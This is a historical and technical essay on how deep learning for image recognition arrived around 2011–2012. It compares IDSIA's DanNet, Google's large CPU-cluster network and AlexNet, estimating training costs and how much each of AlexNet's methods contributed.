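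The committee made about a seventh as many errors as the best method without a neural network. This was a larger relative lead than AlexNet's, which had a little more than half the runner-up's error. But the older methods already got about 96% of the signs right, so a vision researcher could see the result as a refinement of work on an easy problem. Signs have standard shapes and colours, and the contest supplied images already cropped around each sign.

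### IDSIA's network and AlexNet compared

The table compares one network from IDSIA's traffic-sign committee with AlexNet. The weight count for IDSIA's network is the sum of the weights in the layers that Stallkamp and colleagues list.

| | IDSIA, 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | GTX 480 and GTX 580 | two GTX 580 |
| Input picture | 48 × 48 pixels, colour | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
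| Categories | 43 | 1,000 |
| Training pictures | about 39,000 | 1.2 million |
| Weights | about 1.5 million | 60 million |
| Units | tanh | ReLU |
| Weight changes | after every picture | after every 128 pictures |
| Measures against overfitting | random shifts, rotations and scaling | random crops, mirror images and dropout |

Cireşan's group in Lugano was already using AlexNet's main ingredients, apart from dropout and ReLUs, which are units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These ingredients included GTX 580 cards, which the group had 21 months before AlexNet's victory. The biggest differences were in scale. An AlexNet input had about 22 times as many pixels, and the training set had about 30 times as many pictures.

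Cireşan's group had nevertheless trained a network on a large set of handwritten Chinese characters, with 938,679 examples in 3,755 categories, nearly four times as many categories as the ImageNet contest had. One pass through the data took 3.4 hours, and the group estimated that training a network would have taken more than a year without the graphics card. The characters were only 48 by 48 pixels and had no colour, so each one required far less arithmetic than a photograph did in AlexNet.

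### Whether it could have won the 2011 ImageNet contest

IDSIA did not enter the ImageNet contest in 2011, although the October deadline came nine months after the group described its convolutional network.

Training time would have been a serious problem. The Chinese-character network requires about 75 million multiplications to classify one picture, and AlexNet about 720 million. At the speed of the Chinese-character run, one pass of AlexNet through 1.2 million pictures would have taken

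3.4 hours × (720 ÷ 75) × (1.2 million ÷ 938,679) ≈ 42 hours,

and 90 passes would have taken about five months on one card.

The estimate is more favourable if it is based on the group's largest NORB network. That network needed roughly 1.1 billion multiplications per picture, more than AlexNet, and a pass through 24,300 training pictures took 2,080 seconds. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken 19 hours per pass and ten weeks for 90 passes. With four cards training separate networks from January to October, the group could have finished between 7 and 15 full-length runs. Krizhevsky could have finished about 60 in a year on his two cards.

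Most of this gap came from software. The weights changed after every picture, so the card could use each weight on only one picture at a time. Cireşan and colleagues had also left out much of the possible tuning because their code was "fast enough" for the problems they had, and they wrote that further tuning was possible if later problems needed it. A programmer with Krizhevsky's skill could have made the code much faster without new hardware.

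Accuracy would also have been a problem. Xerox won the 2011 contest with an approach that got 45.7% of first guesses wrong on the 2010 contest's pictures. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) reports that a large convolutional network got 48.6% wrong on the same pictures without dropout and 42.4% with it. A similar network from IDSIA without dropout would therefore have finished slightly behind Xerox, and tanh units would probably have raised its error by several more points. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, 2016), a network tested on ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 pixels got 40.1% of first guesses right with tanh and 47.1% with ReLU.

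That test may exaggerate the difference, since the network's other settings came from a design that used ReLU. A committee of networks would also have recovered some of the lost accuracy, although averaging five networks reduced AlexNet's top-5 error by only 1.8 percentage points. Without changes to its method, IDSIA would most likely have lost to Xerox, though it might have beaten some of the other teams. Second or third place would have interested neural network researchers but given other vision researchers little reason to change their methods.

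Someone who brought AlexNet's methods to Cireşan's group in Lugano in January 2011 would have found suitable cards, working convolutional code and a public dataset. Even at the code's existing speed, each card could probably have completed at least one full training run in time. AlexNet's single-network error of 18.2% would have beaten Xerox's 25.8%. So a lack of hardware or labelled pictures no longer prevented a win in 2011. The group lacked a few methods and faster code, and had focused on other contests.

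### Schmidhuber's claim for DanNet

Schmidhuber later named the convolutional network DanNet, after Dan Cireşan. In *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, Schmidhuber (2021) argues that it was the first pure deep convolutional network to win computer vision contests, and that it won four in a row before AlexNet won any. The contests involved recognizing Chinese handwriting (May 2011), recognizing traffic signs (August 2011), outlining structures in images (March 2012), and finding signs of cancer in tissue images (September 2012). He describes AlexNet as similar and writes that ReLU and dropout helped but are "not really required to win vision contests". In his view, the only really important task at the time was to speed up known methods with GPUs.

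In an announcement in March 2012, before AlexNet existed, Schmidhuber (2012) listed the group's contest victories, called its traffic-sign entry the only method that outperformed humans, and stressed that it needed no unsupervised pre-training. The contest organisers' results confirm the traffic-sign victory, though his 2021 post gives the error as 0.56% rather than their 0.54%.

Others, including LeCun, accept that IDSIA came before AlexNet. In *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that many people name AlexNet as the first, although Cireşan and colleagues published a year earlier. He adds that the Cireşan paper cites earlier GPU networks, including ones from Microsoft and Bonn.

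The disagreement is about DanNet's influence. Hsu, in the Computer History Museum's account of AlexNet, calls DanNet a milestone but says its results came from smaller datasets and did not change the field of computer vision. Hinton reviewed the account, so its judgement is not fully independent. Hsu also dates all four of DanNet's contest wins to 2011, but Schmidhuber dates two of them to 2012.

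The other entries in the 2012 ImageNet contest support Hsu on this point. The teams ranked just below AlexNet were still using hand-designed features more than a year after the traffic-sign final, where convolutional networks took the top two places among the machine entries. Schmidhuber's group did not present DanNet at a leading computer vision conference until July 2012, which left those teams little time to respond, but the traffic-sign result had been public since the previous summer.

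Schmidhuber's view of ReLU and dropout holds for the contests DanNet won. It is harder to defend for ImageNet, where Toronto's single network without dropout fell short of the best conventional method. GPU speed alone would not have made that network win.

IDSIA may also have influenced AlexNet directly. Hinton and colleagues cite the group's 2010 digit paper in their dropout work as an example of using transformed images to improve a network. The Toronto laboratory therefore knew of the paper by the summer of 2012. By then the two groups had similar results on CIFAR-10. Toronto's best single network had an error of 15.6% without distorted images, and IDSIA's averaged about 16% with them. But nobody has shown that Krizhevsky needed IDSIA's example, and he had written his own convolutional code before he started on ImageNet.

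## Google's 16,000-core experiment, 2011–2013

While Cireşan's group used four graphics cards in one computer, Google trained a neural network on 1,000 machines without graphics cards. Jeff Dean, one of the engineers behind Google's search system, had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks on many processors at once. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he recalls that the 32 processors in his department's parallel computer were far too few for real problems. He thinks there was enough computing power and large enough datasets only from 2008 or 2009. He returned to neural networks at Google in late 2011 and reused ideas from his thesis.

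Andrew Ng, whose Stanford group had aimed for 100 million weights in 2009, worked on the project as a visitor. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, Dean and Ng (2012) explain that the network would learn from unlabelled pictures, as at Stanford, and that they suspected a much larger network would be much more accurate. Google had the computers to try this, so the project is a good test of how much computing power could achieve without AlexNet's other ingredients.

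### A billion weights and no labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) describe the network in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. It takes a 200-by-200-pixel colour image and passes it through three stages, each of which filters, pools and normalises its input.

In the first stage, each filtering unit computes a weighted sum of 972 numbers, the three colour values for each pixel in an 18-by-18 patch. Every unit has its own weights, whereas a convolutional network reuses the same weights across the picture. Le and colleagues considered separate weights closer to biology, and expected them to let the network learn to ignore other changes in a picture as well as shifts in position. Using separate weights also brought the total to a billion. Le and colleagues compare this with about 10 million in other large networks, but Ng's own group had trained one with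 96 million, so the increase was closer to tenfold than a hundredfold.

A pooling unit squares the outputs of neighbouring filtering units, adds them up and takes the square root. If two filters output 3 and 4 and the rest output 0, the pooling unit outputs 5. If the object moves slightly and the outputs become 4 and 3, the pooling unit still outputs 5, so the next layer receives the same value. Normalisation subtracts the average of the surrounding values from each value and divides the result by the typical size of the differences nearby, so a faint pattern and a strong one produce similar numbers.

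Without labels, the network needs some other goal. Le and colleagues trained each stage to minimise this quantity, added up over all the pictures:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the stage's input, W₁ holds the filter weights, and W₂ holds a second set of weights used to reconstruct the input from the filters' outputs. The first term is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the input, so minimizing it favors filters that preserve information. The second term adds up the outputs of the pooling units, where Hⱼ specifies which filters belong to pooling unit j and ε is a small constant. The researchers set λ, the weight of this term, to 0.1.

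The second term rewards sparsity, meaning that few pooling units are active for any one picture. It also tends to put filters that respond to the same things into the same pool, because this makes the sum smaller. For example, filters with outputs 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they feed the same pooling unit, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they feed different ones. Le and colleagues trained all three stages at the same time by adding their objectives together.

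### Splitting the training over 1,000 machines

The training images were single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Le and colleagues split each copy of the network over 169 machines with 16 processor cores each. Each machine held the weights for one region of the image. Each unit took input only from a small patch, so machines mostly needed to exchange values along the borders between regions.

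Five copies of the network ran at once on 845 machines, each processing a fifth of the pictures. Other machines, called parameter servers, stored the current weights in 256 parts. In the simplest version of the method, a copy fetches the latest weights, processes 100 pictures, works out how each weight should change, and sends those changes back, all without waiting for the other copies.

Some changes are therefore out of date when they arrive. Suppose copies A and B both fetch a weight of 0.50. B finishes first and raises the weight to 0.51. A then sends an increase of 0.02, which it calculated for a weight of 0.50, and the server adds it anyway to get 0.53. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, which describes Google's software, acknowledges that there was little theory to show this was safe but reports that it worked very well. The alternative was to make every copy wait for the slowest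 machine.

Google's software, DistBelief, let a researcher define what each unit computes and handled the communication between machines. Training the billion-weight network took three days.

### The face unit and its controls

Le and colleagues then tested whether any units had learned to recognise faces. They ran every unit on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counted any output above each threshold as "face", and kept the best score. They repeated the test with cats, using the same proportion of positive examples.

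| Method | Faces, % correct | Cats, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit in an untrained network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| Best unit after training without faces | 72.5 | |
| Best of 100,000 random picture patches used as linear filters | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Best unit after training without normalisation | 78.5 | 69.3 |
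| Best unit in the full network | 81.7 | 74.8 |

The cat unit made the project famous, but the face unit was more accurate. The best face unit got 18.3% of the 37,000 test pictures wrong, about half the 35.2% error rate from always answering "no". The best cat unit made a little over a quarter fewer errors than always answering "no".

Choosing the best of so many units inflates the score, since some will do well by luck. The best unit in the untrained network scored only 2.2 points more than always answering "no", so this effect was small. Le and colleagues also removed every training picture in which a standard face detector found a face and trained the network again. Its best unit then did no better than a simple filter, so the original unit had learned about faces from the faces in the videos.

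The researchers still needed labelled pictures to find out which unit responded to faces. That unit was wrong almost one time in five, so it was of little use as a practical face detector. The ordinary detector they had used to remove the faces was better.

*Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee's blog post from that week, took the result as evidence that "raw computation is now the key limiting factor for machine learning". The post argues that for twenty years nobody had known how to use a machine a million times faster. But the same amount of computing achieved very little without a suitable design. Le and colleagues had also given other unsupervised methods 1,000 machines for three days. Two deep networks of more conventional design reached 72.3% and 70.9% on faces, and a clustering method reached 72.5%, although it worked on pictures shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. All three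 did worse than the best random patch.

### What the network did on ImageNet

Le and colleagues next added an output unit for each ImageNet category and trained the whole network on half of the labelled pictures, keeping the other half for testing. For this experiment, the unsupervised pre-training had included ImageNet pictures as well as YouTube frames. They also trained a network of the same design from random weights, using labels alone.

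| First guesses correct, % | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result they cite | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Google's network, pre-trained without labels | 19.2 | 15.8 |

Dean and Ng described the rise from 9.3% to 15.8% as a 70% improvement and credited the vast amounts of unlabelled data on the web. The experiment with labels alone does not support that explanation, because it achieved about two-thirds of the gain, reaching 13.6%. Pre-training added the other 2.2 points, a real but modest benefit for a method that was supposed to make labels less important.

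The 15.8% figure isn't directly comparable with AlexNet's result in the contest, where one of its five guesses was right for more than 80% of the pictures, because the two tests were very different. AlexNet had five guesses and 1,000 categories, so random guessing would have succeeded 0.5% of the time. Google's network had one guess and about 22,000 categories, so random guessing would have succeeded less than 0.005% of the time. With so many categories, more of them also look alike.

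Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also tested AlexNet, with one extra convolutional layer, on the collection of about 10,000 categories, which allows a fairer comparison. They too trained on half the pictures, and their network's first guess was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 19.2% for Google's. The exact split may have differed, but that would not explain a gap of 13 points.

Later results on the 22,000 categories support the same conclusion. *Poseidon* (2015), a paper about training on several graphics cards, reports 23.7% accuracy for a network modelled on AlexNet after three days on eight cards. The network had 120 million weights, about an eighth as many as Google's. Microsoft's Project Adam had reached 29.8% with 62 machines in ten days. *Poseidon* warns that the tests were not standardised. Both teams also had the advantage of knowing AlexNet's design.

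In June 2012, Google had far more computing power than Krizhevsky and the same labelled pictures, and had trained a very large network on them using labels alone. The network did not share its weights between positions, and the paper mentions neither dropout nor ReLUs. These results show that by 2012 a team could have plenty of computing power and data and still fail to produce a network like AlexNet because it lacked the right method, though they can't show how much each difference mattered.

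### How much arithmetic the cluster did

The cluster was much larger than the calculation required. Because the network doesn't share weights, it uses each one about once per picture. At six FLOP per weight and picture, one pass through the YouTube frames takes

1 billion weights × 10 million pictures × 6 = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A server core of that period could in theory do about 20 billion FLOP/s, assuming eight operations per clock cycle at 2.5 GHz. Over three days, 16,000 such cores could have done about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One pass would therefore have used less than 0.1% of the cluster's capacity. Le and colleagues do not give the number of passes, but even ten would have used about 0.7%. Ten passes would have taken about as much arithmetic as all of AlexNet's training, which ran on two gaming cards.

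Some of the capacity went to parameter servers, which did not run the network, and to cores on the other machines that only read data or sent messages. Machines also spent time waiting for one another. Dean and colleagues report that a similar network with 1.7 billion weights ran a little over 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15% of what it could do alone. With 169 machines per copy, the loss was probably greater, but waiting would still have reduced each machine's contribution only to perhaps a tenth. Either the program's arithmetic was also far slower than the processors allowed, or the network made many more than ten passes.

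### Why Google used processors

In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), a recorded conversation, Dean says the team used 16,000 processor cores "because that's what we had in our data centers".

The technical reason Dean and colleagues gave in 2012 was that graphics cards sped up training very little if the network did not fit in their memory, which was typically less than 6 gigabytes. A billion four-byte weights take up 4 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed for changes to them. The cards Krizhevsky used had 3 gigabytes each. But the problem arose largely from the decision not to share weights. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up only 0.24 gigabytes, although its training needed much more memory for other data.

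Google's researchers also showed that a cluster with enough machines could train a smaller network, a speech model with 42 million weights, faster than a graphics card could. One copy of the network trained only 2.2 times as fast on eight machines as on one, and adding more machines slowed it down. By running many copies at once, the cluster reached the same accuracy as a single card in less than a tenth of the time. The fastest method used 200 copies, which would have taken 1,600 machines if each copy ran on eight, as in the basic version. This made sense for a company that already owned the machines and wanted results quickly, but a university laboratory could not have copied it.

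### The same kind of network on three servers

Ng returned to graphics cards at Stanford. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) describe a three-server system that could train a network with a billion weights in a couple of days. (COTS stands for "commodity off-the-shelf", and HPC for "high-performance computing".) Each server held four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 gigabytes of memory each, so 12 cards did the work of Google's 1,000 machines.

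Coates and colleagues first had to solve a communication problem. The weights of a network with 250 million of them would fill 1 gigabyte. If every card kept its own copy, it could work out the changes to the weights in milliseconds per picture, but sending those changes to another server over an ordinary network cable would take at least 8 seconds. They therefore divided the network by position, as Google had done. With four cards, for example, each would handle a 100-by-100-pixel quarter of the picture and fetch only the values it needed from its neighbours. They also connected the servers with InfiniBand, a supercomputer network that could carry up to 56 gigabits per second.

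The cards also ran the network slowly. Each unit took input from its own patch with its own weights, so the standard matrix routines did not apply, and the group's first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. The researchers then changed the network slightly, grouping the units into blocks in which every unit took input from the same patch. The card could then multiply a table of the weights of 96 units by a table of the same patch from 96 pictures. This raised the speed of the main calculations to between 702 and 885 billion FLOP/s.

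The GTX 580, the type of card used to train AlexNet, was even faster on these calculations when overclocked, at 798 to 1,015 billion FLOP/s. Cireşan's group already had GTX 580s in January 2011. A group with the right software and network equipment could probably have run Google's experiment on graphics cards at about the time Google began it on CPUs.

The replication also gives a rough idea of how much of Google's cluster was necessary. Twelve cards running at 800 billion FLOP/s each for two days can do at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 2% of what Google's 16,000 cores could in theory have done in three days.

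### What the experiments cost

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) gives Wired's estimates of about $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's. Google's figure is probably too low, since a million dollars for 1,000 machines is only $1,000 for each 16-core server. The article describes Stanford's system as 16 servers, but their 64 graphics cards alone would have cost about $32,000, at roughly $500 each, so the $20,000 makes sense only for the three-server version. On these figures, graphics cards made the equipment at least 50 times cheaper.

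The purchase price mattered less for Google, because it already owned the machines and could use them for something else after the three-day run. Renting 16,000 cores for 72 hours, or about 1.15 million core-hours, would have cost about $58,000 per run at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour.

A well-funded laboratory could have afforded a single run at that price, but not the many runs needed to find the right settings. Sixty runs, about as many as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could complete in a year, would have cost about $3.5 million. Once a researcher owned the cards, each further run cost little more than electricity. Even Le and colleagues chose their network's settings partly to fit the computing they had, and they varied only two of them, the size of the patches and the number of maps, to see how the face result changed.

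### Larger networks without better results

Coates and colleagues used all 16 servers to train a network with 11.2 billion weights. A pass through 10 million YouTube pictures took about 17 hours. The first stage trained very quickly and the two upper stages took two passes each, so the whole run lasted about three days. They compared its best units with those in a network of 1.8 billion weights.

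| Best unit, % correct | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Upper bodies | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Cats | 73.0 | 69.4 |

The network with six times as many weights did worse on all three tests, and extensive tuning improved its results only slightly. Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms and acknowledged that they had not yet found a combination of method and design that used the extra weights well. Ng's group had argued in 2009 that slow training was holding unsupervised learning back. Four years later, the group could train networks more than a hundred times larger than its original target, but the results on these tests had stopped improving.

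Other laboratories kept building larger networks anyway. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built software for a network with 15 billion weights, according to *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That'll Supercharge AI* (2015), which also reports that Google was moving to graphics cards. Dean says that in 2013 he helped start Google's programme to design its own neural network chips. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post about DistBelief, says that the software's performance had long been surpassed but that parameter servers were still widely used.

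Researchers went back to using labels for object recognition. In the Latent Space interview, Dean describes how Google came to train networks on 300 million images sorted into categories, work that led to a 2014 paper. He still regards the 2012 experiment as a success because it convinced his team that larger networks would give better results. That belief was useful to Google, but AlexNet gave much stronger evidence for it in image recognition. Learning without human labels had its great success later, with language models that learned to predict the next word in a text.

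## AlexNet's methods and what each contributed, 2012

Google's experiment suggests that labelled pictures and plenty of computing power were not enough without the right methods. Most of AlexNet's methods were years old, but its makers published one of them, dropout, only in July 2012. If AlexNet needed dropout to win, the timing of the breakthrough depended partly on know-how, however good the hardware already was.

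### From pixels to a label

AlexNet takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters over it in steps of four pixels, which gives 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. Max-pooling shrinks these maps to 27 by 27, and a second convolutional layer filters them. After another round of pooling come three more convolutional layers with no pooling between them. A last round of pooling leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 values, which pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each to 1,000 output units.

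A function called softmax turns the scores of the output units into probabilities. If three categories have scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1. It then divides each result by their total to get probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. Training raises the probability of the correct category.

The counts in this table follow from the layer sizes in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

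| Layer | Filters or units | Output maps | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 | 307,000 | 224 million |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 664,000 | 112 million |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 442,000 | 75 million |
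| 6 | 4,096 units | | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units | | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| 8 | 1,000 units | | 4.1 million | 4 million |

The convolutional layers do 92% of the multiplications but contain only 4% of the weights, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues had two separate problems. Fast convolution code made training fast enough to be practical, but they needed another way to keep nearly 59 million fully connected weights from overfitting the training images. They also could not simply use fewer convolutional layers, because removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 percentage points, even though those layers contain few weights.

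### Half a network on each card

According to the team's contest slides, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, training used about 2 of the 3 gigabytes of memory on each GTX 580, so the network would not have fitted on a single card.

Krizhevsky put half of each layer's filters on each of two graphics cards. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, a filter takes in only the maps on its own card, so the second layer's filters are 48 maps deep although the first layer produces 96. The third layer and the fully connected layers take in values from both cards. Limiting the exchange to a few layers kept communication time acceptable, and the cards could read each other's memory directly. In every training run, the split led the first-layer filters on one card to respond mostly to shapes regardless of colour, and those on the other mostly to colours.

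The team also trained a network on a single card, with half as many filters in every convolutional layer except the last. The two-card network's top-1 error was 1.7 percentage points lower and its top-5 error 1.2 points lower, and it trained slightly faster. Adding 1.2 points to AlexNet's single-network top-5 error of 18.2% gives about 19.4%, which would still have beaten the 25.8% that won the 2011 contest. A researcher with only one card could therefore have come close to AlexNet's result.

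### ReLU

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal in each unit by the slope of that unit's non-linear function. For tanh, the S-shaped function that Cireşan's group used, the slope is small whenever the input is far from zero. At an input of 2, the slope is 0.07, so only 7% of the error signal gets through, and a second such unit would reduce that to 0.5%. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), so its slope is 1 for any positive input and the whole signal gets through.

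Krizhevsky and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, choosing the best learning rate for each. With ReLUs, the network reached a 25% error on its training images six times as fast. They found that the speedup varied from network to network, but that ReLUs were always several times faster. If the factor of six held for AlexNet, a run of five or six days would have taken about a month with tanh, and a year would have allowed 11 runs rather than about 60. ReLU thus provided a speedup that would otherwise have required faster hardware. The researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

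A network that fits its training pictures faster is not necessarily more accurate on new ones, so later tests on ImageNet are better evidence. In experiments by Mishkin and colleagues, switching from tanh to ReLU raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points. Having two to three times as many training pictures would have helped about as much, since a ReLU network trained on 400,000 pictures was almost as accurate as the tanh network trained on all 1.2 million (39.3% against 40.1%). A network with no non-linear function apart from max-pooling reached 38.9%, so tanh added very little. A network with sigmoid units, which use an older S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, did not learn.

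But these results depend on the rest of the method. When Mishkin and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard range, the sigmoid network reached 47.5%, slightly more than the plain ReLU network. Older units could therefore have worked on ImageNet, but only with a technique that appeared in 2015, and in 2011 ReLU was by far the simpler solution.

Kunihiko Fukushima, who later built the Neocognitron, used the rectified linear function in a vision model in 1969. In 2009 LeCun's group studied a similar function, the absolute value of tanh, on the small Caltech 101 dataset. Vinod Nair and Hinton published a paper in 2010 on using rectified linear units in restricted Boltzmann machines. AlexNet's makers took the name from that paper, so the years of unsupervised learning research in Toronto contributed at least one method directly to AlexNet. The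 paper was already public when Cireşan's group described its tanh network in January 2011. Switching to rectified linear units would have meant changing a line or two of code in each of the forward and backward passes.

### Normalisation, pooling and altered pictures

In the first two layers, AlexNet also reduces a unit's output if units in neighbouring maps are strongly active at the same position. This is called response normalisation. It replaces each output a with

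a ÷ (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75,

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five maps, the unit's own and usually two on either side. If a unit outputs 100 and its neighbours output nothing, S is 10,000 and the result is about 44. If all four neighbours also output 100, S is 50,000 and the result falls to 23. A strong response therefore counts for more when it is unusual. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare the method with the contrast normalisation that LeCun's group had tested in 2009. Pinto and colleagues had also tried models in which neighbouring units damped one another that year.

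Max-pooling usually divided a feature map into separate blocks, such as 2-by-2 squares. AlexNet used 3-by-3 blocks that moved two values at a time, so neighbouring blocks overlapped. The researchers noticed that networks with overlapping blocks overfitted slightly less.

One of the two ways Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton altered the training pictures was by cropping them. They scaled every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on a random 224 by 224 patch or its mirror image. With about 32 possible positions in each direction, this gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture, although most of them are nearly identical. Without these crops, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. They also used crops in testing, averaging the network's predictions for ten patches of each picture, which lowered the top-1 error from 39.0% to 37.5%.

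The second alteration changed the colours. The researchers found the three main directions in which pixel colours vary across ImageNet, the largest of which is usually from dark to light. Each time a picture came up, the program drew three random numbers and shifted all the picture's pixels by those amounts in the three directions. The picture then looks like the same scene in slightly different light, so its label stays correct.

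Altering training images was common practice by 2012. Cireşan's group had distorted images of digits in 2010. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt's *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) had called a large training set the most important practice, ahead of using a convolutional network, and cited similar work on handwriting from 1996.

### The settings for training

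Krizhevsky changed the weights after every batch of 128 pictures, using this rule:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg
w ← w + v

Here w is a weight, v is the change made to it, g is the average rate at which the error changes with that weight, and ε is the learning rate. The term 0.9v, called momentum, carries over most of the previous change. If g stays the same from batch to batch, the changes grow to ten times the size they would be without momentum, but if g keeps switching sign, they largely cancel.

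The middle term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Researchers normally use it to reduce overfitting, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that it also lowered the error on the training pictures and was important for the network to learn at all. They adjusted the learning rate by hand, starting at 0.01 and dividing it by ten whenever the error on held-out pictures stopped falling, which happened three times.

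The initial weights also had to be chosen carefully. A ReLU whose input is negative for every picture has an output and a slope of zero, so it never learns. Krizhevsky drew the weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.01 and gave many units a starting constant of 1, which made their inputs positive at first. The size of the random weights also affects how strong a signal is when it leaves a layer. In the largest layer, each unit adds up 9,216 inputs. Random terms partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number. Since 0.01 × √9,216 = 0.96, signals leave the layer about as strong as they entered. With weights a tenth as large, signals would leave with a tenth of the strength and vanish after several such layers.

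In the paper that introduced dropout, Hinton and colleagues write that they tried different sizes until one worked, usually after a few attempts. They had no theory for choosing the right value.

Good advice from smaller problems could mislead researchers working on larger ones. Simard and colleagues, who wanted to dispel the belief that training neural networks required "arcane black magic", had tried momentum and weight decay on MNIST, found that neither helped, and recommended leaving them out. They were right about digits, but a group that followed their advice on ImageNet would have left out weight decay, which AlexNet's makers considered important. Learning what worked on photographs took experience with a large collection of them, and hardly anyone could get that experience before 2010.

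### Dropout

Each time a picture passes through AlexNet in training, every unit in the first two fully connected layers has a 50% chance of being switched off. A unit that is off outputs zero, and its weights receive no error signal from that picture. In testing, all the units are on, but the program halves their outputs. Suppose four units each output 3 and feed the next layer through weights of 1. In training, two are on in an average pass, for a total of 6. In testing, all four are on, and halving their total of 12 also gives 6.

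Without dropout, units can come to depend on one another. One unit might respond wrongly to a certain picture while another cancels the mistake, which works on the training pictures but fails on new ones. Dropout removes the second unit half the time, so training favours units that are useful on their own.

Dropout is also a fast way to average many networks. Two layers of 4,096 units can be switched on and off in 2⁸¹⁹² combinations, and each combination is a slightly different network that shares its weights with all the others. Halving the units' outputs during testing approximates the average of the networks' predictions. Statisticians had averaged separately trained models since at least the 1990s, in a method called bagging, but training many large networks took too long. Dropout only doubled the training time, from two days to four for an ImageNet network that Hinton and colleagues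 trained on a single GTX 580.

The cleanest evidence in "Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors," the 2012 paper on dropout, comes from smaller problems. The same deep belief network, pre-trained on digits, made 118 errors on the MNIST test when its training was finished with ordinary backpropagation and 92 when dropout was added. On the TIMIT speech recordings, dropout reduced the error from 22.7% to 19.7%.

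On images from the 2010 contest, the top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it, compared with Xerox's 45.7%. The paper's main text reads as though dropout were the only difference between the two networks. But according to an appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they caused serious overfitting without dropout. The 6.2-point gap is therefore the combined effect of dropout and the layers it made usable.

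The table lists these results alongside the other methods. Effects are percentage-point reductions in top-1 error, and the figures come from AlexNet's creators unless the table names another source.

| Method | Earliest known use | Later use before AlexNet | Measured effect on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1969 | 2010 | 7.0 (Mishkin and colleagues) |
| Dropout | 2012 | | 6.2, with two added layers |
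| Response normalisation | 2009 or earlier | | 1.4 |
| Colour changes | 2012 | | more than 1 |
| Overlapping max-pooling | 1989, without overlap | 2010, without overlap | 0.4 |
| Random crops and mirror images | 1996 or earlier, for similar changes | 2003 and 2010 | no figure, but a much smaller network without them |
| Momentum | 1986 or earlier | in common use | no figure |
| Small random initial weights | 1986 or earlier | in common use | no figure |

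ReLU and dropout each contributed more than normalisation, colour changes and overlapping pooling combined. ReLU had been in the literature since 2010, so dropout was the only important method that a team in 2011 could not have looked up.

### A 2011 entry without dropout

On these figures, a single Toronto network without dropout would have had a top-1 error 2.9 points higher than that of Xerox, the 2011 winner, and 1.5 points higher than the 2010 winner's 47.1%.

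A team could have improved on that single network. A second card was worth 1.7 points and colour changes at least 1. Averaging five networks reduced AlexNet's top-1 error from 40.7% to 38.1% on the 2012 pictures, a gain of 2.6. If the same gains applied without dropout, the error would have been

48.6 − 1.7 − 1.0 − 2.6 = 43.3%,

or 2.4 points better than Xerox. This is probably optimistic, because the researchers measured all three gains on networks with dropout, and a larger network without it would have overfitted more. Mishkin and colleagues also found that several improvements together bring somewhat less than the sum of their separate gains. Averaging might have helped more than this, though, since dropout already does some of the work of averaging.

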